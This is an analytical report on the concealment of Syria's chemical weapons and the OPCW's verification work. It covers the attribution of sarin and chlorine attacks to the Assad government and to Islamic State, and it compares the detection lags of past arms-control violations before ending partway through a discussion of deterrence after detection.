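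Syria acceded to the CWC on 14 September. On 27 September the OPCW's executive council adopted a programme for destroying the arsenal. The UN Security Council backed it the same day in resolution 2118 and threatened further measures if Syria did not comply, although Russia could veto them. The CWC took effect for Syria on 14 October, and the government had 30 days from then to submit its declaration.

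### What the deal achieved

Sources usually put Syria's declared stockpile at about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Al-Bab (2025), a website on Middle Eastern politics, found in OPCW documents that Syria had disclosed 41 chemical facilities at 23 sites. The OPCW now counts 26 declared locations, perhaps because Syria later added to its declaration.

Other countries removed the declared chemicals in 2014, during Syria's civil war, and have since destroyed all of them. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Governments paid more than €48 million into a trust fund for the work.

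This was a real achievement because Assad's forces could no longer use those chemicals, and no armed group could seize them when his government collapsed. Ghouta remained the deadliest chemical attack of the war, as one would expect if the arsenal had shrunk, though fear of American strikes may also have restrained Assad.

The OPCW certified only the destruction of what Syria had declared, so the removal did not prove that Syria had no chemical weapons left, although some people took it that way. The Assad government later acknowledged that its first declaration was incomplete.

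### How inspectors tested the declaration

In 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to look for gaps and contradictions in what Syria had submitted. The team had four main kinds of evidence to compare with it:

- **Samples.** If a laboratory finds a chemical agent, or the compounds it breaks down into, at a place where Syria had declared no such agent, Syria has to explain how it got there.
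- **Documents.** Orders, production logs and transport records may mention a batch or a building that the declaration does not.
- **Interviews.** Former weapons staff can say what they made and where, and the team can check their accounts against one another.
- **Quantities.** The amount of agent that Syria made should equal what it used, lost, destroyed and handed over.

As with Iraq's growth media, this arithmetic could show that material was missing but not what had become of it.

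Syria amended its declaration repeatedly, usually a sign that the earlier version had left something out. According to Al-Bab, some of the omissions may have been unintentional, which is plausible for a secret programme with poor records. But suspicion of deliberate concealment grew, and in 2016 Ahmet Üzümcü, then head of the OPCW, issued a scathing report on Syria's conduct.

The OPCW has raised 26 "outstanding issues", which are specific questions that Syria has to answer about its declaration. By May 2026 it had resolved seven. The other 19 included questions about large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might never have declared, or whose fate inspectors could not verify.

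The work was slow partly because the team depended on the government it was checking. The United Nations' *Security Council, in Briefing, Told 'Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies' Persist* reports that the two sides met in autumn 2023 for their 25th round of consultations, after a break of more than two and a half years. The team had taken samples from two sites during a limited visit earlier that year. Syria responded to the laboratory results with written explanations, which the OPCW had to translate and assess. Britain's delegate complained that the team was entitled to inspect any site in Syria but had been able to visit only a few.

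### An agent in buried barrels

Samples taken after Assad's fall point to a gap in Syria's declaration but leave much about it unknown. In August 2025, inspectors sampled decaying, buried barrels, and analysis found a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products. The inspectors returned on 11 January 2026 to take four more samples, and OPCW-approved laboratories found a second agent.

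The breakdown product suggests that the first agent had been there for some time. Finding a second agent makes it harder to dismiss the barrels as one stray batch. But inspectors can't determine from chemistry alone who buried the barrels, how much agent Syria had made, or whether it made the agent nearby or only dumped waste there. They need documents and accounts from people who worked in the programme for that.

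By combining such evidence, the OPCW had concluded by May 2026 that at least four of the places it had visited since Assad's fall might be sites that Syria should have declared. In January the number had been two, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. The May conclusion was tentative because inspectors still had to establish what had gone on at each place.

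### Sarin that Syria had supposedly given up

The strongest evidence before 2024 that Syria's declaration was incomplete came from outside the declaration process. In April 2020, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice in March 2017, almost three years after the declared chemicals had left the country. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, an article published by the Syrian Network for Human Rights, reports that the OPCW's executive council inferred that if Syria had used sarin in 2017, its declaration could not have covered the whole programme.

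This was better evidence than the gaps in Iraq's accounts, because poor record-keeping could explain those gaps but not a sarin attack. But the inference depends on investigators having identified the right attacker, and Syria and Russia disputed that.

In July 2020 the council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the 2017 attacks and all its remaining chemical weapons, and to resolve the outstanding issues. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the OPCW's member states suspended its rights to vote, stand for election to the council and hold office in the organisation, which they had never done to a member before.

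### Why couldn't the inspectors find the weapons?

By then the OPCW had known for years that the declaration was incomplete. It had good evidence that Syria still had chemical weapons, but that evidence did not show where they were. The use of sarin in 2017 proved that Syria had kept or made some, but the sarin could have come from any of many buildings. The OPCW now has information that more than 100 locations, besides the 26 declared ones, may have been involved in chemical weapons work.

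No government asked for a challenge inspection in Syria. The OPCW's executive council ordered extra inspections there in 2020, but in May 2026 the organisation was still waiting until it was safe to carry them out. Inspectors who reached the right building would still have needed someone to explain what had happened there, and people who had worked in Assad's secret programme had good reason to fear talking to foreigners.

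A gap in the accounts was therefore enough for the OPCW to withhold its approval and for member states to punish Syria, but not enough to disarm it. Assad's government could tolerate the OPCW reporting for more than ten years that the declaration was inaccurate.

### What changed after Assad fell

Syria's obligations stayed the same when rebels led by Ahmed al-Sharaa took power in December 2024, because treaties bind states regardless of who governs them. But the new government had no reason to protect Assad's secrets, and exposing them could help it build the better relations it wanted with the West.

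OPCW teams began visiting suspected sites in March 2025. By late May 2026 they had visited more than 20 locations, taken 19 samples and interviewed former weapons experts. In January 2026 the Syrian authorities gave them 34 sealed boxes of documents, and in March three more boxes with over 7,500 pages. By June Syria put the total at more than 60,000 pages, and by November at more than 100,000. Syria's OPCW envoy, Mohamad Katoub, said the country had also detained 18 people for alleged involvement in the programme, including senior military, political and technical officials (The National, 2026).

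The work was still dangerous. Some sites lay near mines, and the OPCW withdrew its staff on 17 March 2026, after the American and Israeli war against Iran made the region unsafe. Israel had also bombed known Syrian chemical weapons stocks after Assad's fall, to keep them from what its foreign minister called "radicals". Those strikes may have destroyed evidence as well as weapons.

In early May 2026, a team visited several undeclared locations in central Syria and near the northern coast. It found dozens of chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, along with equipment, thousands of pages of documents, and chemicals that included ingredients for sarin. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), which reprints a UN News report.

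Nineteen of the 26 issues were still open on 29 June, so the UN News report goes too far in saying that the discovery "closes a long-standing gap" in Syria's accounts. France's delegate was more accurate when he told the Security Council that the find was only beginning to show how much Assad had hidden.

The find makes it very hard to believe that all the omissions were innocent. An official might forget a laboratory or misreport a quantity, but bombs and rockets stored at several undeclared locations are harder to overlook, especially when foreign inspectors have been asking about missing munitions for more than ten years.

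### What Syria added, and what it has destroyed

On 15 June the new government amended the declaration. It added:

- one more production facility;
- a chemical used to make nerve agents;
- empty chemical munitions;
- two storage sites, at Al-Qutayfah and Homs.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, told the Security Council that Syria was using the storage sites to hold the newly discovered items, ThePrint reports. The sites show where the weapons went after inspectors found them, which may not be where Assad's officials had kept them.

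In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the aerial bombs found in May, the first chemical munitions whose destruction it had verified in Syria since 2014. The bombs fell under the CWC's Category 3, which covers unfilled munitions and equipment for releasing chemicals. Destroying them removed no chemical agent, although Syria's UN ambassador, Ibrahim Olabi, spoke of destroying "chemical materials", and Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) says that the plans approved in July included nerve agent ingredients. The destruction still mattered because an empty bomb is the part of a chemical weapon that an air force can't easily replace with ordinary industrial goods.

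More finds followed. Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's new head, says in Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026) that in early November a team identified equipment that had "probably" served to produce or use chemical weapons. Such equipment is often dual-use, so the inspectors will need to establish what it was for.

### The missing cylinders

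The new government has also lost 75 undeclared cylinders. In January 2026, when inspectors visited locations around Aleppo, it emerged that the cylinders had disappeared from a place the OPCW already knew about. The Syrian army opened an investigation and sent the OPCW its preliminary findings, but in late May the OPCW was still waiting for the rest.

The OPCW's report does not specify what the cylinders contained. They might have been empty, or they might have held chlorine, which Assad's forces used as a weapon but which also has ordinary uses such as treating water. Thieves could have taken them for scrap. Even a cooperative government can fail to guard a site, and an unguarded site is a poor source of evidence even when inspectors know its exact location.

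### Russia's objections

In 2023 Russia's delegate told the Security Council that Syria had fully met its obligations under resolution 2118. The munitions found in May 2026 contradict him. In June 2026 Russia instead questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame for the finds and said the organisation had "long ago compromised itself". In September its ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, said he had "reasonable doubts" about findings against Assad's government and asked for clear, verifiable evidence (quoted in The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era*, 2026). He accused the OPCW of dragging out the dispute over the declaration for more than a decade. At the same meeting Russia praised Syria's progress in destroying the materials.

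Nebenzya's demand for evidence is reasonable. The OPCW announced the May find while it was still analysing the chemicals, and control of many sites had changed hands since December 2024. The present Syrian government also benefits from blaming its predecessor. But the complaint about delay is weak, because the inspectors made much faster progress once they could visit the sites and read the files. Anyone who doubts that the weapons were Assad's needs to explain how else dozens of bombs and rockets, including some rockets that match those fired at Ghouta, got to several sites.

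### Why did Syria get its vote back?

The OPCW's executive council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026. Sixty-seven countries sponsored the decision, and the council adopted it by consensus.

Under the 2021 decision, Syria was to regain its rights only after it had completed every measure demanded in July 2020. In May 2026 the OPCW reported that Syria had completed none of them. But in November 2025 the member states had already allowed the council to restore the rights on the basis of progress. They added that this applied only to Syria's circumstances and set no precedent.

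This was a sensible exception. The suspension was meant to pressure a government that was hiding weapons, and keeping it would have punished a new government that was helping to find them. Syria may now have less to gain from finishing the work, however. Abdulghany stresses that the decision leaves all of Syria's obligations in force, does not accept the declaration as complete, and does not affect anyone's criminal responsibility for the attacks.

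Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting* reports that in late November the Syrian delegation asked for a joint timetable to finish the inspections and destruction. The delegation also wants the special measures against Syria to end. Syria's envoy, Katoub, doubts that the declaration will ever be fully accurate, and cited Israel's air strikes as one reason in an interview quoted by Flatoff (2026) in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*.

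## How was responsibility for Syria's chemical attacks established?

Syria and Russia denied that the Syrian air force carried out the 2017 sarin attacks. They said armed groups staged such attacks to turn world opinion against the government.

A blood sample can show that a victim was exposed to sarin, but not who released it. To identify the attacker, investigators need other evidence, such as bomb fragments and flight records. Even proof that the government carried out an attack is evidence of a hidden stockpile only if Syria was required to give up the chemical used. Syria had to give up sarin, which has no ordinary civilian use, but it could keep chlorine for purposes such as water treatment.

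### Three investigating bodies

The OPCW created its Fact-Finding Mission in 2014 to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons in Syria. The mission had no mandate to identify the attackers. For example, the OPCW (2017) concluded that sarin or a similar substance had affected many people in the attack at Khan Shaykhun, but it did not name an attacker.

In 2015 the Security Council set up the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify those responsible. The Council had to renew the mechanism's mandate periodically, so Russia could end it with a veto. Russia vetoed one renewal on 24 October 2017, two days before the mechanism blamed Syria for the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun. It vetoed two more on 16 and 17 November, and the mechanism closed.

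Russia complained that the investigators had neither gone to Khan Shaykhun nor taken samples at Shayrat, the air base from which the bomber had supposedly come. They did not go to the town because it was in a war zone, under a group that the UN lists as terrorist, and somebody had filled the crater with concrete. They took no samples at the base because a single chemical bomb would have left little trace on a site covering about ten square kilometres. But they did visit the base that October, and taking a few samples would have removed an easy objection.

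Governments that wanted the work to continue turned to the OPCW's conference of member states, where no state has a veto. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks* reports that two thirds voted in 2018 to create the Investigation and Identification Team. Syria and Russia called it illegal, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*.

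The identification team names an attacker when it has "reasonable grounds" to do so, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. It is not a court and cannot compel anyone to give evidence. It leaves judgments about treaty violations to the OPCW's member states and the UN, and judgments about individual guilt to the courts.

### The crater at Khan Shaykhun

On the morning of 4 April 2017, sarin killed about 100 people and injured at least 200 more in Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in north-western Syria. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017) describes how investigators started with eight possible explanations. Only two fitted the release of sarin: an aircraft had dropped a bomb, or somebody had set off a device on the ground to incriminate the government.

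The sarin came from a small road crater that was absent from satellite pictures taken the day before. Syria argued that an explosive charge of up to 10 kilograms, placed beside a 25-litre container of sarin, had made the crater. The mechanism's outside experts thought this unlikely. Such a charge would have badly damaged the surroundings, yet a metal cabinet three to five metres away had no significant holes. A large piece of metal also lay deeper in the crater than a surface explosion would probably have driven it. The experts concluded that a heavy object had hit the road at high speed, most likely a bomb with a small bursting charge.

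The evidence about aircraft was weaker. One flight map showed a plane about five kilometres from the town at the time. The pilot of a Syrian Su-22 bomber said he had come no closer than seven to nine kilometres and had dropped conventional bombs elsewhere. A weapons expert thought a bomb released at those distances could have hit the town, depending on the plane's height, speed and path. The mechanism acknowledged that it had found no specific information confirming whether a Syrian Su-22 had attacked Khan Shaykhun. The government also contradicted itself, announcing in April that its planes had bombed the town at around noon, while an air force representative later told the investigators that no Syrian aircraft had attacked it that day.

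Medical records for 57 of 247 patients gave admission times earlier than the attack, and ten patients had apparently reached a hospital 125 kilometres away by seven o'clock. The mechanism did not investigate these times, and said that they might reflect either staging or poor record-keeping in the chaos. It should have investigated them, because critics would obviously question them. However, wrong admission times could not explain the crater or the origin of the sarin.

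### Impurities in the sarin

Some by-products of making a chemical remain in it as impurities. Investigators can use these to work out how a batch of sarin was made, and sometimes to link it to a particular supply of ingredients. The OPCW had kept samples of Syria's main sarin ingredient when it removed the declared stockpile in 2014, so the investigators could compare them with the sarin from Khan Shaykhun.

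A laboratory tested five of the stockpile samples and found an unusual impurity, PF6, in all of them. The samples from Khan Shaykhun also contained PF6. Two of the five stockpile samples contained a second impurity, which leaves two other kinds of marker in finished sarin. The laboratory found both kinds in the Khan Shaykhun samples.

Hexamine, a compound that Syria used in its sarin, also suggested that the ingredients came from Syria's programme. It would have proved little by itself because it has ordinary uses, such as solid camping fuel, but the combination of markers was much harder to explain any other way.

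The mechanism concluded that the sarin's main ingredient had very likely come from the Syrian government's stockpile, but added that this did not show who had released the sarin. Rebels could in theory have stolen some. The identification team later looked for signs of theft and found none, and Syria insisted that its stockpile had always been under its full control.

### The sealed plugs from Ltamenah

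The evidence against the air force is stronger for the attacks on Ltamenah, a village about 15 kilometres from Khan Shaykhun. Sarin affected at least 16 people there on 24 March 2017 and at least 60 on 30 March. The identification team's first report (OPCW, 2020) relies on bomb fragments, flight data, witnesses and the same kind of chemical comparison.

Specialists concluded that the fragments very probably came from the M4000, a chemical bomb that only Syria made. Two filling plugs from the second attack were still intact, and technicians had considerable difficulty opening them. The plugs contained chemicals that matched Syrian sarin. Anyone staging the attack with an empty bomb would have found it extremely hard to put these chemicals inside the plugs afterwards. The bomb's fuze had also worked normally on impact.

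The OPCW had not collected the fragments itself, and it received one from the first attack almost eleven months later. The team traced that fragment's history through interviews and through videos whose locations a specialised institute had confirmed. It disregarded another piece whose origin and history it could not establish.

Local spotters, who listened to pilots' radio messages to warn residents of air raids, tracked an Su-22 from Shayrat air base to Ltamenah on 30 March. Only the Syrian air force flew Su-22s in the area. According to other sources, the plane left the base at 5:36 and returned at 6:03. Because the base is about 95 kilometres from Ltamenah, the bomb must have fallen several minutes before six, which fits witnesses' estimate of "approximately" six o'clock.

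The lack of publicity after the first attack is also evidence against staging. The OPCW learned of the attack only while investigating Khan Shaykhun. A group that had obtained Syrian sarin and bomb parts to blame the government would very likely have publicized the attack.

The detailed chemical analysis is in a confidential annex, so the public cannot check it, but every OPCW member state could read it, including Syria and Russia. The team believed such attacks required orders from the highest levels of the armed forces, though it could not establish who had given them.

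The findings did not establish where the air force got the bombs and the sarin. Syria said it had converted 2,000 chemical bombs into conventional ones and used them before joining the CWC, but the OPCW could not verify this. The impurities in the sarin may not show whether it came from old ingredients or a new batch made in the same way.

### Why was chlorine harder to police?

Chlorine purifies water and is used to make products from paper to medicines. The CWC does not list it among its specially controlled chemicals, and governments need not declare ordinary stocks. But the treaty defines chemical weapons by their purpose, so chlorine counts as one when somebody intends to poison people with it. Syria needed chlorine for clean water, so the OPCW could not take it away along with the country's declared sarin ingredients.

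Chlorine also leaves less distinctive evidence than sarin. On 25 March 2017, between the two sarin attacks on Ltamenah, a cylinder of chlorine broke through the roof of the village's cave hospital. A surgeon who was operating at the time died a few hours later. The identification team acknowledged that no single chemical proves the use of chlorine gas or reveals its origin. An independent medical expert could not be highly confident from the patients' records alone that chlorine had caused their symptoms, but soil close to the cylinders contained more chloride than soil 50 or 150 metres away.

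To identify the attacker, the team relied mainly on how the cylinder had arrived. It was about 38 centimetres across, and the hole in the roof was at least 50 across. Witnesses and intercepted messages described a helicopter, and the rebels had no air force.

The team had better evidence for its fifth report, which the OPCW (2026) published in January. It concerns an attack on 1 October 2016 at Kafr Zeita, where a chlorine cylinder hit a cave system near a hospital and injured 35 named people. The OPCW had held the cylinder since April 2017, so specialists could examine its internal corrosion, paint and brass valve for the effects of chlorine. Syria's new government also gave the team documents and full access to the country, which Assad's government had refused. The team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinder while operating under the Tiger Forces, an elite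 army unit. In a correction two months later, the OPCW (2026) pointed out that industrial gas cylinders have multiple uses, so tracing one to its maker does little to identify who turned it into a weapon.

### Who did the investigators blame?

By January 2026 the two bodies had attributed 13 attacks, ten to the Syrian government and three to Islamic State, the jihadist group that held much of eastern Syria at the time of the attacks. The table combines the joint mechanism's findings, as listed by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, with those of the identification team.

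| Date of attack | Place | Chemical | Attributed to | Body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2014 | Talmenes | Chlorine | Government | Joint mechanism |
| 16 March 2015 | Sarmin | Chlorine | Government | Joint mechanism |
| 16 March 2015 | Qmenas | Chlorine | Government | Joint mechanism |
| 21 August 2015 | Marea | Mustard gas | Islamic State | Joint mechanism |
| 1 September 2015 | Marea | Mustard gas | Islamic State | Identification team |
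| 15–16 September 2016 | Umm Hawsh | Mustard gas | Islamic State | Joint mechanism |
| 1 October 2016 | Kafr Zeita | Chlorine | Government | Identification team |
| 24 March 2017 | Ltamenah | Sarin | Government | Identification team |
| 25 March 2017 | Ltamenah | Chlorine | Government | Identification team |
| 30 March 2017 | Ltamenah | Sarin | Government | Identification team |
| 4 April 2017 | Khan Shaykhun | Sarin | Government | Joint mechanism |
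| 4 February 2018 | Saraqib | Chlorine | Government | Identification team |
| 7 April 2018 | Douma | Chlorine | Government | Identification team |

The findings against Islamic State show that the investigators did not automatically blame the government. At Umm Hawsh, for instance, the mortar shells had a range of only one to two kilometres and came from the direction of Islamic State's positions. But Islamic State had no allies on the Security Council, so blaming it carried little political risk.

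Investigators have named an attacker in only some incidents, so the ratio of ten to three does not show how many chemical attacks each side carried out. When the identification team began work in June 2019, the Fact-Finding Mission had found use or likely use in 39 incidents, and the joint mechanism had dealt with six of them. The team gave priority to attacks with many casualties and good evidence. It has since named an attacker in six of the remaining 33 incidents and in one later case, Kafr Zeita, which the mission did not report on until 2022.

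### The dispute over Douma

The attack on Douma, near Damascus, caused the most bitter argument, because two of the OPCW's inspectors objected to how it handled the case. One yellow cylinder lay over a hole in a roof terrace, and another lay on a bed in a different building. Government forces took the town soon after the attack. OPCW inspectors first reached the site two weeks after the attack, when residents had already buried the dead. The Fact-Finding Mission found no nerve agent, but in March 2019 it concluded there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon.

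Two months later an internal engineering assessment leaked. Its author, the inspector Ian Henderson, had examined the cylinders in Douma and thought it more likely that someone had placed them by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them. A second inspector, who had worked on the mission's interim report in 2018, complained that edits had made the evidence for chlorine look stronger than it was. He pointed to very low concentrations of chlorine compounds in the samples. Leaked minutes also showed that toxicologists the OPCW consulted had doubted that the victims' symptoms fitted chlorine exposure.

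The OPCW first replied that Henderson's assessment concerned responsibility for the attack, which was outside the mission's mandate. In February 2020 it published an inquiry into the leaks, which found that both men had breached confidentiality. According to the inquiry, Henderson played only a minor supporting role and lacked much of the evidence, and the second inspector left before the mission did most of its analysis. These are reasons to give their conclusions less weight, although their supporters dispute the inquiry's description of Henderson's role. But the inquiry was about confidentiality and did not settle the scientific questions.

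The identification team addressed several of those questions in 2023. Arab News' *Watchdog blames Syria’s air force for deadly chlorine attack* (2023) reports that the team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the team also tested several theories backed by Russia and could not substantiate them.

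The team answered Henderson's main objection with new engineering studies, which found the damage consistent with cylinders falling from the air. It also proposed that people died quickly because the cylinder on the terrace ruptured and rapidly released chlorine into the building below, at concentrations high enough to kill them before they could escape. This explanation is hard to confirm without post-mortem examinations, but it fits the position of the cylinder over the hole.

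The mission's final report answered the objection about low concentrations less directly, relying on which chlorine compounds the laboratories had found rather than how much of each. The OPCW has also never fully explained in public why the interim report left out the toxicologists' doubts. It said that disagreement within a team is normal, which is true, but it should have told readers that its own advisers disagreed.

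This is a fair criticism of the OPCW, but it does little to support the claim that rebels staged the attack. Anyone who believes it has to explain how else 43 people died. The findings on Khan Shaykhun and Ltamenah rest on separate evidence, so they would hold even if the OPCW had been wrong about Douma.

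## What made concealment possible, and what ended it?

Outsiders doubted Syria's chemical declaration within about a year but did not find the missing bombs for twelve years. By contrast, inspectors missed Iraq's uranium enrichment for nine years, then exposed it within weeks. The length of a detection lag therefore depends on whether it is measured from the start of a violation to suspicion, to proof or to admission.

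### How long did each violation stay hidden?

The figures in brackets are years since the start of the violation.

| Violation | Start | First suspicion | Strong proof | Admission or physical confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | March 1975 | October 1979 to March 1980, reports of an epidemic (5) | October 1989, a defector (14½) | February to May 1992, Yeltsin's admission (17) |
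| Soviet radar | 1981–82 | July 1983, a satellite photograph (½–2½) | February 1985, comparison with other radars (2–4) | October 1989, Shevardnadze's speech (7–9) |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | About 1982 | May to June 1991, a defector and uranium particles (9) | June 1991, photographs of calutrons (9) | July 1991, a new declaration (9) |
| Iraqi biological weapons | April 1991 | Late 1994, import records (3½) | April 1995, unexplained growth media (4) | July to August 1995, Iraq's admissions (4) |
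| North Korean enrichment | 1994–2000 | 2002, foreign purchases (2–8) | November 2010, a visit by American scientists (10–16) | September 2009, an official statement (9–15) |
| Syrian undeclared weapons | November 2013 | 2014, gaps in the declaration (about 1) | April 2020, a finding that Syria had used sarin (6½) | May 2026, discovery of munitions (12½) |

The starting dates are the least certain. The Soviet biological violation legally began when the BWC took effect, but counting from the signature in 1972 would add three years to each lag. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), a study from a hawkish American research institute, dates the start of work on the radar to 1981 or 1982. If the count starts from the decision in 1979 instead, the lag before the admission is ten years. The date for Iraq's enrichment work could be wrong by a year or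 so. Iraq's biological programme was under way by 1987, but its first clear breach of a binding rule was the false declaration of April 1991. North Korea may have begun buying equipment soon after it signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994, or several years later. Only Syria's date is nearly exact, because its declaration was due in mid-November 2013.

The dates of first suspicion are for specific suspicions that have become public. Before 1982 Israel already thought Iraq wanted a bomb, and from 1991 UNSCOM was looking for germ weapons, but neither had yet found the clues that led to the hidden work. Intelligence agencies may have had earlier suspicions they have never made public.

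The dates for "strong proof" depend on a judgement about when a careful outsider should have been convinced. Someone who distrusted a lone defector might have waited for Ken Alibek to confirm Pasechnik's account in 1992. Someone who accepted the finding on Khan Shaykhun in October 2017 would cut Syria's lag to four years. The photographs immediately showed the Siberian radar's location, but Washington called it only "almost certainly" a violation until February 1985. North Korea's dates are out of order because the government announced its enrichment fourteen months before any foreigner is known to have seen the plant.

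All six violations eventually came to light, so the table can't show how long a well-kept secret lasts. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out that the public would not know of a nuclear weapons programme that was hidden well enough. It also gives reasons to think there have been few such programmes, including that new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. Even so, the true average lag is probably longer than these cases suggest.

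The cases differ most in how long it took to get from suspicion to proof. It took about ten years for the Soviet germ weapons, eight for North Korea's enrichment and six for Syria's chemical weapons. It took under two years for the radar, a building that satellites could see. In Iraq, a defeated country where inspectors could go almost anywhere, it took months for the biological programme and weeks for the calutrons.

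### What helped the violators?

Six violations by four governments are too few for statistics, but some pairs are alike in most respects and differ in one that matters.

Inspectors' lack of access to undeclared sites probably helped concealment most. Before 1991 the IAEA inspected Tuwaitha regularly and missed the enrichment there. In May 1991 it returned with the right to visit sites that Iraq had not declared, and by the end of June its inspectors had photographed the calutrons. After the war, the inspectors also had information from a defector and satellite pictures about where to go. But even with that information, Iraq could have turned them away from a military site under the old rules without breaking any obligation.

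Weak treaties only partly explain how violations stayed concealed. The CWC, unlike the BWC, allows challenge inspections, but Syria's munitions stayed hidden because no government requested one and the OPCW could not safely reach many sites.

The next greatest help to concealment was a site that looked ordinary. American satellites found the Soviet Union's radar within about two and a half years of the start of construction, whereas proof about the germ weapons took more than fourteen. A closed political system can't explain that difference, because the Soviet Union was building the radar and running Biopreparat in the same years, with the same leaders, censorship and Security Council veto. Koch and colleagues note that a right to on-site inspection would not have found the radar any sooner, because only satellites could find it. Satellites were no use for detecting a weapons laboratory in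 a Leningrad street.

A site's appearance mattered more than its size in keeping it hidden. Iraq and North Korea both put their enrichment equipment in large halls. The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) says that satellites can easily identify the distinctive bunkers where states already store nuclear weapons. The main problem in finding undeclared stocks is knowing where to look, because a government can hide them somewhere other than a bunker.

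Dual-use technology and civilian cover made sites look ordinary, and each made the other more convincing. They delayed proof more than they delayed suspicion, as Biopreparat's clean tanks did in 1991. In Iraq, the cover failed when the quantities became too large to be plausible for civilian use. Concealment does not require dual-use technology, however. Syria hid bombs and ingredients for sarin, which take up little space.

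Foreign analysts' mistaken assumptions did the most damage in Iraq, where they were watching for centrifuges and few expected calutrons. Hansen (2011), in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, lists Iraq in 1991, Libya and North Korea among the cases that surprised observers. Intelligence agencies can also overestimate a threat, as they did before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but this is not their usual error. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a study of American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina, found that agencies did not habitually inflate the risk unless they anticipated an arms race.

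Powerful protectors mattered more after suspicion had arisen. In 1991 no great power shielded Iraq, and the Security Council gave inspectors sweeping rights. Russia shielded Syria and used its veto to end the joint investigation into chemical attacks, but the OPCW doubted Syria's declaration almost from the start and said so publicly. By the late 1990s France, Russia and China were inclined to lift sanctions on Iraq, and Iraq had a better chance of resisting inspectors without losing everything.

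Compartmentalisation is the hardest cause to judge. The Guardian reports that Pasechnik, although he ran an institute, said he was unaware for a long time that his work violated the 1972 treaty. Such ignorance leaves fewer people with a reason to object. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, and more than fourteen years passed before one who knew enough reached the West, but closed borders and fear of the KGB could explain that delay just as well as compartmentalisation. Strict clearances certainly limited what each defector could prove.

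### What exposed them?

The sources of exposure contributed very unequally. In rough order of importance, they were:

1. Insiders. Pasechnik supplied the proof about Biopreparat, an Iraqi defector told American officials about the calutrons, and Hussein Kamel's departure led Iraq to admit that it had filled bombs. National Academies call human intelligence the surest way to locate a hidden store, and note that even Iraq and North Korea have had high-level defectors. But insiders can also invent things, as Curveball did.
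2. Inspectors with wide access. In Iraq they turned tips into photographs, documents and a count of missing supplies. They did much worse without good leads, as at Iraq's biological sites in 1991.
3. A change of government. This raised no suspicions, but it brought Yeltsin's admission, opened Stepnogorsk to American visitors and led to the find in Syria. The New Arab's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons program recovered* reports that Syrian teams, after months of work with the inspectors, located more than 70 rockets and bombs. Abdulghany (2026), in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, adds that the finds included hexamine, the compound that had helped to link Assad's forces to earlier sarin attacks. A new government can provide insiders, files and access all at once, but nobody can plan an inspection system around one.
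4. Procurement records. These gave the best early clues to Iraq's germ weapons and North Korea's centrifuges. They came close to proof only in Iraq, where inspectors could demand an explanation and check it. The same kind of evidence misled the CIA over Iraq's aluminium tubes.
5. Samples. A laboratory can settle a narrow question, such as whether victims inhaled anthrax, and leave a wider one open. The uranium traces from North Korea might have come from Pakistan.
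6. Satellites. They settled where the radar stood and which way it faced, and they led inspectors to an Iraqi barracks. They contributed little on Soviet germ weapons.
7. Accidents. The Sverdlovsk leak was the only one that mattered, and it gave Washington a reason to suspect a military institute. It did not expose Biopreparat, and scientists could not trace the cloud to its source until after Yeltsin had confessed.

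The order would be different for suspicion alone. Procurement records and satellites would move up, and a change of government would come last.

### What did detection achieve?

Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought governments worried too much about catching violators and too little about what to do next. His article "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961) dealt mainly with a proposed ban on nuclear tests. He argued that even a very good inspection system will not deter a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

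A year earlier, in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) described four possible consequences for a violator. World opinion might turn against it. The injured country might respond politically, take military measures to restore the position it would have had without the agreement, or take military measures that went further. In the later article, he doubted that world opinion would have much effect, partly because people forget quickly, and thought that political and economic penalties would probably fail without military ones.

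Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, explains why Iklé thought restoring the military balance was not enough to deter cheating. If the injured country does only that, a cheat gains by escaping notice and loses nothing by getting caught. Iklé called this "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter cheating, the injured country has to be visibly ready to spend more on defence and risk an arms race.

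The argument can be put as a simple formula. Suppose that successful cheating is worth *G* to a government, that others have a chance *d* of detecting it, and that they have a chance *r* of responding effectively if they do. An effective response takes away the gain and adds a penalty *P*. Without one, the government keeps *G*. On average, cheating is worth

(1 − *dr*)*G* − *drP*.

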